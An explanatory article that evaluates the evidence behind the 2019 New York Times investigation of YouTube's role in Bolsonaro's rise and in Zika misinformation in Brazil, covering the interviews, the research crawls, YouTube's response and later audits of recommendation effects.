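# "How YouTube Radicalized Brazil": the 2019 New York Times investigation and its evidence

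## What the Times reported and whom it interviewed

"How YouTube Radicalized Brazil" is an investigative article by Max Fisher and Amanda Taub, published in The New York Times on August 11, 2019. They argued that YouTube's recommendation system, which chooses the videos the site suggests or plays next, had steered Brazilians toward far-right and conspiracy channels and so helped Jair Bolsonaro, for years a marginal lawmaker, become president. They also argued that the system had spread false claims about the Zika virus, which led frightened families to refuse vaccines and mosquito control. The Times's television series *The Weekly* broadcast a companion episode on FX the same day. The episode ran for 25 minutes, according to TheTVDB's *The Rabbit Hole* (2019). The NZ Herald and other papers abroad reprinted the article.

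Fisher and Taub wrote a Times column on world affairs from London, and had already reported on Facebook's part in mob violence in Sri Lanka. In January 2019, as Washington Monthly quotes them, they began to ask whether online radicalization could reach beyond a few extremists to "large swaths of an entire society". They went to Brazil because it already looked like a case of this: it was YouTube's second-largest market after the United States, and a far-right president had just taken office. Choosing a country this way is sensible for finding a story, but it is a poor way to learn how often such radicalization happens.

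"How YouTube Radicalized Brazil" combined interviews with measurements by research teams at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and Harvard. YouTube disputed the researchers' methods.

### How YouTube chose the next video

In the late 2010s, YouTube recommended videos mainly on its homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video, and the next video in that panel often started automatically. YouTube describes its basic method as comparing viewers. If many viewers who like the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, the system may recommend jazz to you, even if you have never looked for it. In the same way, it could recommend political rants to a guitar student because other guitar students had watched them.

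Until 2012 YouTube's recommendation system mostly favoured videos that people were likely to click. Uploaders exploited this with misleading titles and thumbnails, so YouTube added watch time, the minutes users spend viewing. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a later version built on neural networks. One model picks candidates from the whole catalogue, and a second ranks them by expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to one user). *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains that ranking by clicks alone rewards clickbait that viewers soon abandon.

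Suppose people click one video 10 times per 100 showings and stop watching after 30 seconds, so it earns 3 seconds per showing. Another video gets only 4 clicks per 100 showings but holds people for 10 minutes, so it earns 24 seconds per showing and ranks far higher. The model learns to estimate these values from past impressions, weighting each click by how long the user then watched. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) calls this technique weighted logistic regression. The calculation does not consider politics, so a two-hour tirade does as well as a two-hour concert if people finish both. YouTube says that it also uses surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

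The story centers on a change to this software, which Fisher and Taub call new and powerful but do not date. Two months earlier, their colleague Kevin Roose had dated several changes in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), also published in The New York Times. The switch to watch time came in March 2012. In 2015 Google Brain, the parent company's artificial intelligence division, began rebuilding the system around neural networks; Scientific American gives the same year. YouTube later added Reinforce, an algorithm that Google's researchers designed to widen users' tastes and keep them watching over the long run. The 2015 rebuild best fits Fisher and Taub's account. In January 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules, but Fisher and Taub said that summer that the company had not yet extended its limits on conspiracy content beyond the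 United States.

The article also repeats YouTube's figure that recommendations drive 70 percent of viewing time. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, announced it at a trade show in January 2018, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018). The figure measures the reach of recommendations, not how much viewing they caused, let alone how much political viewing in Brazil. A fan who would have searched for a favourite channel anyway, but finds the new video on the homepage, presumably adds to the 70 percent just as a newcomer does.

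### Brazil before the 2018 election

By then, Brazilians had many reasons to want change. The country had gone through a deep recession, and a corruption scandal had implicated dozens of politicians from both major parties. Congress had impeached President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, and her predecessor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was in jail during the 2018 campaign. Bolsonaro won that election and took office in January 2019. He lost the 2022 election, and the Supreme Court later convicted him of attempting a coup to nullify the result, as Bateman and Stuenkel discuss in *Did the Bolsonaro Trial Really Save Brazil's Democracy?* (2025).

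He was also an early YouTuber. Tubefilter's *New Study Demonstrates YouTube’s Role In Far-Right Radicalization* (2019) reports that he joined the platform in 2009 and had 2.5 million subscribers a decade later, with as many as 30 million views in a month. For years the channel did little for him nationally. Fisher and Taub argue that his views stayed the same while the audience for far-right YouTube grew rapidly, and that this prepared many Brazilians for his message just as the old parties collapsed.

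YouTube's effect is hard to isolate because Brazil was also going through a recession and political scandals. Jair Bolsonaro, an outsider who had railed against the political class for decades, might have found an audience in those years through any medium. A week after the article appeared, the Internet Governance Project (2019), a research group on internet policy, criticized it for a "very simplistic" theory of media that made YouTube responsible for a right-wing takeover of an entire country. That criticism fits the headline but not the text, which gives due weight to the recession and the scandals. In a question session on Reddit, Fisher and Taub called the moment "really vulnerable" and said that the algorithm behaved in roughly the same way everywhere, while countries differed in how open they were to radicalization. On that account, YouTube was one cause among several, and how much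 it contributed remains an open question.

### The political witnesses

Matheus Dominguez, the article's first interviewee, was 17 and lived in Niterói, a city near Rio de Janeiro. He played in a band and practised guitar with online tutorials. He told the reporters that when he was 16, YouTube recommended Nando Moura, an amateur guitar teacher whose channel mixed heavy metal and video games with attacks on feminists, teachers and mainstream politicians. YouTube then recommended other far-right figures, including Bolsonaro. By the time of the interview, Dominguez planned to run for office. A two-hour YouTube film called "1964" had also persuaded him that his teachers had made up the horrors of Brazil's military dictatorship.

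According to the photo captions in SBS's *How YouTube radicalised Brazil*, the reporters had him on camera in late April 2019, so he cannot have turned 16 before 2017. By then, the neural-network system that the article says YouTube had "recently installed" was about two years old, unless the reporters meant Reinforce. His story may well show the system at work, but it does not offer a comparison of before and after the system was installed.

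Maurício Martins, local vice president of Bolsonaro's party in Niterói, spoke more directly about recommendations than anyone else in the article. He said he was killing time on YouTube when it recommended a video by a right-wing blogger, then another, then another. He said he had no ideological background before that, and he called the videos that YouTube played one after the other "my political education". He credited the platform with most of the local party's recruitment and said, "It was like that with everyone."

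Carlos Jordy's testimony differs because he made the videos. He joined Niterói's City Council in 2017 with poor prospects, began posting clips that accused local teachers of indoctrinating students into communism, and two years later sat in the federal legislature. "If social media didn't exist, I wouldn't be here," he said, adding that Bolsonaro would not be president either. He credits social media in general, and a free national audience would help a politician like him a great deal even if every viewer came through search, subscriptions or a friend's link rather than YouTube's recommendations.

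Valeria Borges, a historian and one of the teachers Jordy had accused, described receiving many hateful messages and a climate of fear among her colleagues. Jordy did not dispute this and told the reporters, "I wanted her to feel fear." Their agreement on what happened and why makes this testimony very strong. Other teachers spoke of students who quoted conspiracy videos in class or secretly filmed lessons because YouTube stars had urged them to. Inzaghi D., a 17-year-old student, said he would be watching videos about a game and "all of a sudden it's a Bolsonaro video".

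In São Paulo the reporters visited Movimento Brasil Livre, a right-wing group of mostly young, middle-class activists that had formed to campaign for Rousseff's impeachment. Renan Santos, its national coordinator, showed them a door marked "the YouTube Division", behind which eight young men were editing video. One was working on a picture of Mussolini for a clip arguing that fascism was not right-wing. But Santos called social media a weapon that some people around Bolsonaro wanted to use irresponsibly, and the group's co-founder, Pedro D'Eyrot, described "the dictatorship of the like", in which whatever spreads furthest becomes reality.

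Santos's editing room suggests a second reason for the right's success. Answering questions on Reddit, Fisher and Taub said that organizations like this one gave YouTubers training, resources and support, and that the right was better organized than its rivals and fitted its messages to the platform. A recommender with no political leaning will suggest one side more often if that side makes more videos and makes them better at holding attention. This explanation is compatible with the one suggested by Martins's evening of autoplay, but the two point to different remedies, and interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

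### What the interviews can carry

When people say YouTube changed their politics, their accounts are good evidence of how they understand their own lives but much weaker evidence of how common their experience was. The reporters, working with local fixers and a camera crew, looked for Brazilians with this experience. They do not present a viewer who took Moura's guitar lessons and ignored his politics, though there were presumably many. Dominguez also could not know what he would have believed by 17 if YouTube had shown him only guitar lessons, since Moura already had a wide following and a teenager in a band might have come across him through friends.

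The Brazilian interviews also rely on memory, a weakness that Roose partly avoided in his article for The New York Times. His subject, Caleb Cain, a young American who had drifted into the far right and out again, gave Roose his whole YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. Roose could therefore check which channels Cain had watched and when, including the livestream he put on at 1:41 a.m. on election night in 2016. Fisher and Taub cite no such record for their Brazilian witnesses. Even with Cain's history, Roose could not know what Cain would have watched if the software had suggested something else.

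When a Reddit user asked whether all this would have happened without YouTube, Fisher and Taub answered partly by citing their interviews with the far right. They had expected its members to play down the platform's role and take the credit themselves, but the interviewees seemed "super grateful to YouTube", and one after another said that the movement would never have risen without it. The reasoning is similar to a court's for trusting a statement against interest, since people seldom give away credit they could keep.

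The argument has some force, more for Martins than for Jordy. But a populist movement has its own reasons to say that ordinary people found the truth online, which is a more flattering account of its origins than professional organizing or a rival's imprisonment. Politicians who built their careers on YouTube also advertise their own skill when they call it decisive. And gratitude to a site for hosting their videos free of charge and letting them bypass television is not evidence about its recommendations. The witnesses rarely distinguish the effects of hosting from those of recommendations, and the article's central claim depends on that distinction.

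Fisher and Taub called a claim a conspiracy theory only if it was manifestly false and had done demonstrable real-world harm. They treated extremism as relative. Because they did not want to rule on which opinions were mainstream, they asked whether a user's videos kept growing more extreme. Their example was someone who begins with a speaker who finds taxes a little high and ends with calls for a military takeover. They put this description to Brazilian users, who thought it fair.

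This is a reasonable way to avoid policing opinion, but it defines only a sequence of videos. Radicalization is a person's own movement toward more extreme views, and the article's only evidence of that is the witnesses' accounts. If a video qualifies as a conspiracy video because it did harm, the chosen videos also can't be used to estimate how often such videos do harm.

### Zika, the doctors and Debora Diniz

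The reporters investigated the health claims in Maceió, a north-eastern city that Zika had hit hard. The mosquito-borne virus can cause microcephaly, a birth defect in which a baby's head and brain are abnormally small. Flávio Santana, a paediatric neurologist, said patients had begun telling him about videos that blamed Zika on vaccines and, later, on larvicides, chemicals that kill mosquito larvae in stored water. Many patients refused both. His colleague Auriene Oliviera, an infectious disease specialist, said parents defied her advice even on procedures their children needed to survive, because they had "seen it on YouTube". Mardjane Nunes, who had recently left a senior post at the Health Ministry, said health workers across Brazil reported the same, and she linked refusals of larvicide to a small resurgence of Zika.

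Doctors are better witnesses here than activists because they had nothing obvious to gain by blaming a website and saw the refusals themselves. But they could not see how the videos had reached their patients. For that link, the article relies on timing, placing the first such reports "not long after" YouTube installed its new engine.

The public record supports the doctors' account of the order of events but weakens the inference drawn from it. Brazil had been putting the larvicide pyriproxyfen into water tanks since 2014, before the epidemic, as de Oliveira reported in *Brazil Health Official Defends Controversial Decision to Halt Use of Pesticide* (2016). Rumors about vaccines were already circulating when an Argentine campaign group, Physicians in the Crop-Sprayed Villages, published a report blaming pyriproxyfen for microcephaly. The group had misread a statement by a Brazilian public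 health association. On February 13, 2016, the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul suspended the chemical's use. Edgard Matsuki, who ran a Brazilian rumor-tracking site, said that decision caused the story to spread far more intensely than it had before.

The story was false. Recife, the city with the most suspected cases in 2015, had never used pyriproxyfen, and *The larvicide pyriproxyfen blamed during the Zika virus outbreak* later found that it did not cause microcephaly in zebrafish embryos. The story spread anyway, and Fortune (2016) traced it through the website Tech Times and the conspiracy site NaturalNews. That same week, Times reporters found Zika rumors on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, on foreign websites and in conversation, but did not mention YouTube. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran their report as *Conspiracy theories about Zika spread along with the virus*. According to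 Truth or Fiction, researchers counted more than 19,000 Facebook shares for one post that called the virus a hoax, against 964 for the most popular credible post.

A patient who turned down larvicide in 2016 might have got the idea from a video, a cousin, a film star's post or a state government. We can't tell which from the timing, because YouTube's rebuild and Brazil's Zika outbreak both began in 2015, and the epidemic would have produced rumors whatever software YouTube was running. But doctors were still describing refusals three years later, long after the news sites had moved on. Perhaps YouTube's particular contribution was to keep old rumors easy to find for each newly worried parent who searched, which would be a serious harm, though a different one from starting the scare.

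Health information in Brazil also spread through WhatsApp. Doctors had used the messaging app to work out what Zika was, PBS reported, but health officials could not intercept what else people exchanged on it. CJR's *WhatsApp blamed for spreading misinformation about vaccines in Brazil* (2018) recounts how the app was blamed when rumors about yellow fever vaccine spread in early 2018.

Fisher and Taub took this up in a follow-up story four days after the first, which Slashdot's *YouTube's Algorithms Blamed For Brazil's Dangerous Conspiracy Video-Sharing on WhatsApp* quotes at length. Mobile data in Brazil was expensive, but some carriers let customers use WhatsApp free, so people in poorer areas shared YouTube clips there. Luciana Brito, a psychologist who works with families affected by Zika, helped the reporters see how the two platforms reinforced each other. She estimated that she received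 a serious death threat about once a week. Yasodara Córdova, one of the Harvard team, suspected that many of the clips had first gone viral on YouTube with the help of its recommendations. She may be right, but a mother who watches such a clip in a WhatsApp group received it from another person, so the recommendation system played a part only if it had made the clip popular earlier. The follow-up gives no count of clips to support Córdova's suspicion.

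Debora Diniz, a women's rights activist, suffered the worst harm described in the article. Bernardo Küster, a YouTuber with 750,000 subscribers and Bolsonaro's endorsement, accused her of involvement in the supposed Zika plots, which the far right claimed were meant to end Brazil's ban on abortion. Her phone and email filled with threats of rape and torture, many of which she said echoed Küster's videos. Someone then warned her university that a gunman would shoot her and her students. The police said they could no longer guarantee her safety, and she left Brazil.

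Diniz's abortion advocacy had made her a target long before this, so the hostility did not begin with YouTube. She argued that YouTube's system linked separate accusations for the viewer. One video called her an enemy of Brazil, the next said that feminists were changing family values, and a third said that they took money from abroad. Viewers felt that they had connected these claims themselves when, in her words, "the connection is made by the system". Diniz could speak with authority about the threats, but her experience could not show whether YouTube's software recommended such videos in sequence. Testing that required following the recommendations from one video to the next and recording where they led.

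## The two research teams' measurements and YouTube's reply

Two groups of researchers supplied the measurements in "How YouTube Radicalized Brazil". Virgílio Almeida's team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) studied what people said in Brazilian videos and in the comments. Jonas Kaiser and Yasodara Córdova of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with Adrian Rauchfleisch of National Taiwan University, studied which videos YouTube suggested.

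Press accounts soon confused the two teams. Tubefilter credited UFMG with the server that followed recommendations, but the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube Radicalized Brazil* (2019) attributes the resulting finding to Kaiser, Córdova and Rauchfleisch. The confusion matters because, by Fisher and Taub's account, only the Harvard team looked at recommendations.

### What Brazilians said on YouTube

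Almeida's team analyzed the transcripts of thousands of videos and the comments on them. According to the article's text in the NZ Herald, they found that the audiences of right-wing channels had grown far faster than those of other channels. In the months after YouTube changed its algorithm, positive mentions of Bolsonaro "ballooned", and so did mentions of conspiracy theories he had floated. The increase began while polls still showed he was deeply unpopular. Fisher and Taub took the timing as a sign that YouTube was doing more than reflecting political trends.

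The inference has some force. If YouTube simply mirrored public opinion, praise for Bolsonaro should have risen with his poll ratings or shortly after them, but it rose before them.

But a poll estimates the views of the whole electorate, while political videos and comments on YouTube come only from people who choose to post them. Suppose a candidate's support grows from 5 to 10 percent of voters while most of the others detest him. Polls would still show that he was deeply unpopular, but he would have twice as many supporters, and praise for him online might double too. Activists usually support a politician before most voters do, regardless of the platform they use.

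The timing also does not separate the algorithm's effect from those of the recession, the corruption scandals and the right's better organization, all of which could have contributed to the rise. To do that, the researchers would have needed a comparison, perhaps with similar viewers who did not yet have the new system. Fisher and Taub report no such comparison. They also do not report how many of the right's new views came from recommendations rather than searches, subscriptions or links on other sites, which would have helped.

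On Reddit, Fisher and Taub put the UFMG result more strongly. Replying to a user who argued that extremism on YouTube merely reflected society, they said the UFMG team had found that YouTube "began promoting pro-Bolsonaro channels and videos" before he was popular. Praise for Bolsonaro in transcripts and comments does not show that YouTube was promoting him, so their reply goes beyond the evidence unless the team also had recommendation data that the article leaves out.

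Almeida's team does not seem to have published the Brazilian analysis. The closest published guide to its method is *Analyzing Right-wing YouTube Channels* (Ottoni, Cunha and colleagues, 2018), which Almeida co-wrote. This earlier study of English-language channels compared American conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones's channel and 12 others he endorsed with ten of the most popular news and politics channels. The researchers collected more than 7,000 videos and 17 million comments. They used software to sort the words into 20 categories, such as rage, terrorism and joy, then divided each category's count by the video's total for all 20 to compare long videos with short ones.

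The right-wing channels used more words about killing and terrorism, but hateful words made up a larger share of the comments on the mainstream channels. Such counts are hard to interpret because a commenter who uses a hateful word may be attacking someone, quoting someone or condemning hatred.

The Brazilian analysis must have involved similar choices about which channels to include, what counted as a positive mention and how to treat sarcasm. Outsiders can't check whether praise for Bolsonaro grew as a share of political talk or only because Brazilians were posting more of everything. The UFMG finding is a reason to suspect that YouTube helped Bolsonaro, but without a published method it is weak evidence.

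### Following the recommendations

The Harvard team used a recommendation crawl, a program that follows YouTube's suggestions from video to video and records them. Running on a server in Brazil, the program entered a popular channel or search term, opened the top recommendations, then opened the recommendations beside each of those, and so on, repeating the process thousands of times. According to the NZ Herald text, the recommendations after videos about politics or even entertainment often favoured right-wing channels full of conspiracy theories, such as Nando Moura's. One far-right channel often led to many more. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had united once-marginal channels and then built an audience for them.

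A crawl can show that YouTube linked these channels, but not that it built their audience, because no person watches the videos during a crawl. "Often" is also hard to assess without a number and a baseline, such as the right's share of popular political videos in Portuguese. *The convenience of algorithms*, a separate Brazilian study, has the same problem. It surveyed the videos YouTube recommended most during the 2018 election and found that Bolsonaro's campaign themes were the most common, which is roughly what one would expect in an election he won.

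The entertainment result is harder to dismiss, since someone watching a comedy clip has not asked for politics, but channels like Moura's mix entertainment with politics.

The Internet Governance Project objected that none of the Brazilian work had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It also argued that a map of links shows only that YouTube connects similar videos efficiently, as it would for the left, the centre or any other group, and "proves nothing" about the effect on viewers or elections. The project quoted a Berkman Klein researcher who had written that the algorithms made the connections visible but did not create these channels or their overlapping audiences. It also complained that nobody had measured how much YouTube people watched compared with other media.

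Fisher and Taub had already addressed much of this on Reddit. They explained that although YouTube's code is secret, anyone can observe its inputs and outputs, so researchers can see what the system does even if they can't see why. They pointed to the Harvard team's earlier published work, which used similar methods. They also said that the algorithm was "actively pushing users toward" far-right channels before those users had shown interest in them.

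This is a good reply to the claim that YouTube only gives viewers what they already want, because the server had no preferences to satisfy. But because YouTube compares viewers, its suggestions to a new viewer may still reflect the tastes of earlier ones. The reply also doesn't address the group's second objection, that viewers can ignore a suggestion, or watch the video and disagree with it.

The Internet Governance Project attributed the right's success to its greater activity on the platform. Its evidence was a database on the 2016 American election compiled by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. Guardian reporters had found 382 videos of Donald Trump's speeches in it and 18 of Hillary Clinton's. The group concluded that Trump's supporters had uploaded about 20 times as much as Clinton's. But Chaslot's program had gathered its videos by following YouTube's recommendations, so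 the imbalance could have come from the recommender as easily as from the uploaders.

### The Zika crawl

Some of the Harvard team's Brazilian work later passed peer review. Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Córdova (2021), in *Fighting Zika With Honey*, describe a crawl that started from a search for the word "Zika". They used a browser with no account or viewing history, on a Brazilian server, with the language set to Portuguese. The program collected the top 450 search results and the first ten recommendations beside each one. It then collected recommendations once more, for the newly added videos.

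Without repeats, this would have produced 49,950 videos: 450 from the searches, 4,500 from the first round and 45,000 from the second. The actual total was 20,509 because many recommendations led back to videos the program had already found. The researchers then used software to find communities, which are groups of videos linked much more closely to one another than to the rest. The groups were very distinct, scoring 0.91 on a measure of separation with a maximum of 1. A second program sorted the videos into 200 topics by their titles, descriptions and tags, and the researchers picked out 12 relevant to Zika and health.

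The researchers checked the 20 most recommended videos by hand and noted falsehoods in only one. Some of the most prominent videos came from Drauzio Varella, a Brazilian doctor with nearly two million subscribers. No community centred on misinformation, and no misinformation topic emerged. False videos were mixed in with accurate ones, mostly among the many videos that YouTube rarely recommended. In politics, by contrast, the team reported that one far-right channel led to many others. The scattering of false videos makes the problem harder to fix, because YouTube could not simply find and remove a cluster of them.

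The recommendations did stray from Zika, the leading health topic in the search results. Dengue and chikungunya, two other mosquito-borne diseases, overtook it in the first round of recommendations, while home remedies and HIV became more common. Some paths led to a musician called MC Zika, and others to an old Yugoslav television show, *Žikina dinastija*. Almost half of all recommendations connected videos that shared at least one tag. This looks more like loose association than a steady move toward more extreme material.

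As the subject drifted, misleading videos joined the network. Kaiser and colleagues name three that appeared in the second round. One offered honey and garlic as cures for Zika, and two cast doubt on vaccines. The first has a Spanish title and the other two have English titles. The researchers say that some videos in the Brazilian community also spread myths or promoted home remedies, but they name none. Their three examples are therefore weak evidence of what a Portuguese-speaking parent in Maceió would have seen.

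Kaiser and colleagues stress that misinformation was often, or even always, "one click away". In a crawl, however, every video beyond the search results is one click from another video, because that is how the program finds it. The importance of the finding depends on how likely people are to make that click. Someone choosing at random among ten recommendations would have one chance in ten of picking a particular video, and one in a hundred of following a particular two-step path. But people do not choose at random, and someone who leaves autoplay on sees whatever YouTube puts first. The team's map records only whether a video appeared among the ten, so it cannot show what a viewer like Maurício Martins would have seen by letting the videos run.

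More than three-quarters of the crawl's starting points also ranked below the first 100 search results, much deeper than most people would go, and English videos slightly outnumbered Portuguese ones there. The false videos had fairly small audiences by YouTube's standards. The honey video had 120,491 views and one of the anti-vaccine videos had 9,646, while entertainment videos in the network averaged more than a million. Still, 120,000 views is a lot for a bogus cure, and a false claim can do serious harm even if it reaches only a few parents of sick children.

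Describing the Harvard team's Zika findings, Fisher and Taub had written that YouTube's systems "frequently directed" people who searched for Zika, or even watched a reputable health video, toward conspiracy channels. The published paper does not support "frequently". Its search results were mostly accurate, and the researchers say they could not quantify how much misinformation each round added. They report many videos from conspiracy or alternative-medicine channels in the long tail, but among 20,000 videos, a typical viewer might still not see one often. Fisher and Taub may have relied on a different crawl, since the paper's crawl began only from a search for Zika. They may also have seen an earlier state of YouTube.

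### What YouTube disputed, conceded and changed

YouTube disputed both teams' methods and said its internal data contradicted their findings. It also said its systems did not favour any viewpoint or steer users toward extremism. Farshad Shadloo, a spokesman, said the company had "invested heavily" in reducing harmful misinformation and that authoritative content was thriving in Brazil and was among the most recommended on the site. According to Gizmodo, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, had told the Times earlier that year that extreme videos did not earn more engagement or watch time than others.

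YouTube refused the reporters' request for its internal data and for certain statistics that would have shown whether the researchers were right. A company can have good reasons to protect its users' records and its trade secrets, and the refusal does not prove the researchers' case. But summary figures, such as the share of far-right channels' views that came from recommendations, would not have exposed any individual viewer. Without any figures, YouTube's claim that its data contradicted the findings deserves little weight.

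Shadloo's remark about authoritative content also doesn't rule out that the recommender favoured the right. That December, YouTube's examples of authoritative news sources included Fox News and Jovem Pan, a conservative Brazilian broadcaster.

A YouTube spokesman confirmed the Times's findings on Zika, called the results unintended, and promised to change how the search tool surfaced videos about the virus. The confirmation is the strongest support for the article's health claims, because YouTube could see its own data and had an incentive to deny the problem. But the promised change covered only searches, while Fisher and Taub had written about both searches and recommendations.

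YouTube's broader effort to demote borderline videos, announced in January 2019, reached Brazil late. The company had promised that the effort would also cover harmful misinformation, such as phony miracle cures, but at first it applied only to a very small set of videos in the United States. Demoted videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. On August 28, more than two weeks after the Times investigation, *YouTube tests recommendation changes to prevent spread of borderline content* (The Irish News, 2019) reported that the company had just begun testing the change in Britain.

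In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, YouTube said that it had "begun expanding" the effort to Brazil and four other non-English-language markets. Outside evaluators gave up to nine opinions on each sample video, with doctors advising on medical claims, and YouTube used their ratings to train software that judged the rest. The company reported that in the United States, watch time from recommendations of the videos it targeted had fallen by an average of 70 percent, not counting channels that viewers subscribed to. It gave no figure for Brazil, which the effort had not covered during the 2018 election or for most, if not all, of 2019.

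Kaiser and colleagues do not say when they ran the crawl for the Zika paper, which they submitted in June 2020. The team's research on Brazil had begun by June 2019, when Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) reported in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* that YouTube's recommendations led from sexually suggestive channels to videos of children. The Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* explains that they found this while studying Brazil. The Zika crawl could have taken place before YouTube promised to fix its search tool or up to ten months afterwards.

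If the team ran the crawl before the fix, it is hard to explain why the search results were already mostly accurate when YouTube was admitting to a problem with them, and "frequently directed" looks exaggerated. If they ran it afterwards, a fix limited to search would explain why the search results were accurate but false videos were still a click or two away. In that case, the paper would provide little evidence of what worried parents found in the years the doctors described. Earlier studies that Kaiser and colleagues cite had found misleading claims in between a quarter and a third of the Zika videos they examined, far more than one in 20. A later clean-up might explain the difference, but those studies chose their videos differently, and 20 videos are too few to tell.

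## Later audits, viewing records and experiments

The Harvard team's crawls recorded what YouTube suggested but did not measure what Brazilians watched or came to believe. Other researchers have tried to fill these gaps, mostly with American data. Their conclusions seem to contradict one another, partly because some teams recorded what YouTube showed people, others recorded what people watched, and very few checked whether anyone's opinions had changed.

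### Crawls and trained accounts

Almeida, who led the UFMG work for the Times article, also took part in a much larger study of English-language channels, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019). It compared ordinary media channels with three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, while the alt-right embraced them.

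Ribeiro's team followed individual users through more than 72 million comments. Of the people who commented lightly on alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3 percent had commented only on alt-lite channels in earlier years, and 7.6 percent only on Intellectual Dark Web channels. Media channels never supplied more than 6 percent. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) objected that very few viewers comment and that some do so to provoke. The first objection is sound, but the second is weak, because the team had read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video.

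Comments also can't show how people found the videos. So Ribeiro and colleagues crawled YouTube's recommendations between May and July 2019, without any user history, and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this viewer reached an alt-right channel in about one in 25 attempts by following the related channels that YouTube listed, and in about one in 2,000 by following recommended videos. Even one in 2,000 is an overestimate, because the simulation ignored the more than three-quarters of video recommendations that led outside the channels in the study.

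The lower figure is closer to the evening of autoplay that Maurício Martins described. But it comes from the summer of 2019, months after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in the United States. The researchers warned that YouTube might have promoted the alt-right more earlier.

Ledwich and Zaitsev, writing partly in answer to the Times, recorded the recommendations that YouTube gave an anonymous visitor on 816 political channels. They concluded that the system favoured mainstream media and cable news and "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, replied that this held only for people new to YouTube. Ledwich and Zaitsev had thought it unlikely that the company would treat logged-in users very differently, but McCann pointed to papers by YouTube's engineers that list viewing history among the system's inputs.

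McCann is right, because the software can use a person's viewing history to choose what to suggest. It can offer more of Nando Moura's rants to someone who has finished ten of them and leave them out for someone who only watches guitar lessons. Audits with a blank history and the Harvard crawls may therefore understate how much of this material a sympathetic viewer sees and overstate how much an indifferent one sees.

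Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, supplied the missing history with 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate users. Each one watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political positions between left and right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "Up Next" recommendations for up to 20 videos. To place a video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known conservative (C) and liberal (L) accounts that those people followed:

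slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

If they followed 30 conservative accounts and 10 liberal ones, the video would score 20/40, or +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The homepages matched the puppets' training, with a median slant of −0.25 for those trained on the left and +0.29 for those trained on the right. As the puppets trained on the right followed recommendations, the share of right-wing videos rose from 20 percent at the start to about 27 percent after 20 steps, a 1.37-fold increase. Those videos also became slightly more partisan, moving from +0.78 to +0.83. Puppets trained on the left drifted in much the same way, but those with more moderate training did not move toward the extremes.

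This is evidence of a pull on accounts that already watch partisan videos, though the pull is weak for 20 consecutive recommendations. Every puppet trained on news and political channels, so none resembled Matheus Dominguez, who said he had been learning the guitar.

Two other audits took personal history into account. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube with Reddit and Gab, a site with lax moderation, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme material after an account had engaged with the far right. Brown and colleagues asked 527 real users to navigate YouTube by randomly assigned rules. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they found little sign that people saw only their own side, but found a tilt toward moderately conservative videos. That tilt is compatible with what the Harvard team reported, although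 moderately conservative videos are far less extreme than Moura's.

### What people watched

Unlike people, sock puppets follow every recommendation. Viewing panels avoid this problem because they consist of people who let researchers record what they watch. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans, recorded by the ratings company Nielsen from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of this period came before YouTube's changes, and it includes the years of Bolsonaro's rise, though the viewers were not in Brazil.

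The study found a small and devoted far-right audience. Far-right channels' share of all YouTube viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019, but the group of people who mainly watched them shrank slightly after peaking in late 2016. Members of that group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. About 1 percent of people who mainly watched centrist channels in one month had moved to the far-right group by the next, compared with 4 percent of those who mainly watched right-wing channels.

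Far-right videos were no more common late in a session or in longer sessions. They should have been if recommendations pulled people toward the far right as they watched. This is strong evidence that viewers do not commonly move from a harmless clip to extremist videos in one sitting. It is weaker evidence about slow change over months, since 80 percent of sessions consisted of a single video.

The researchers also looked at the page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video in 36 percent of cases and an outside website in 41 percent. They took this as a sign that most far-right viewing began outside the recommendations. But the homepage, which accounted for another 8 percent, also shows recommendations, so recommendations could have led to about 44 percent of far-right views. The true share may be higher, because the method could miss videos playing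 in background tabs. The same sum for mainstream left-leaning channels is 51 percent, so far-right viewing did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

Nielsen's records did not include which videos YouTube had offered each person. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains that, without this information, it is hard to tell whether someone who watches more and more right-wing videos is being offered more of them or is picking them out of a varied selection.

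In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the videos that YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans and the videos they opened between July and December 2020. Only 6.1 percent of them watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such channels. That 0.6 percent is about seven people, so the exact concentration is uncertain.

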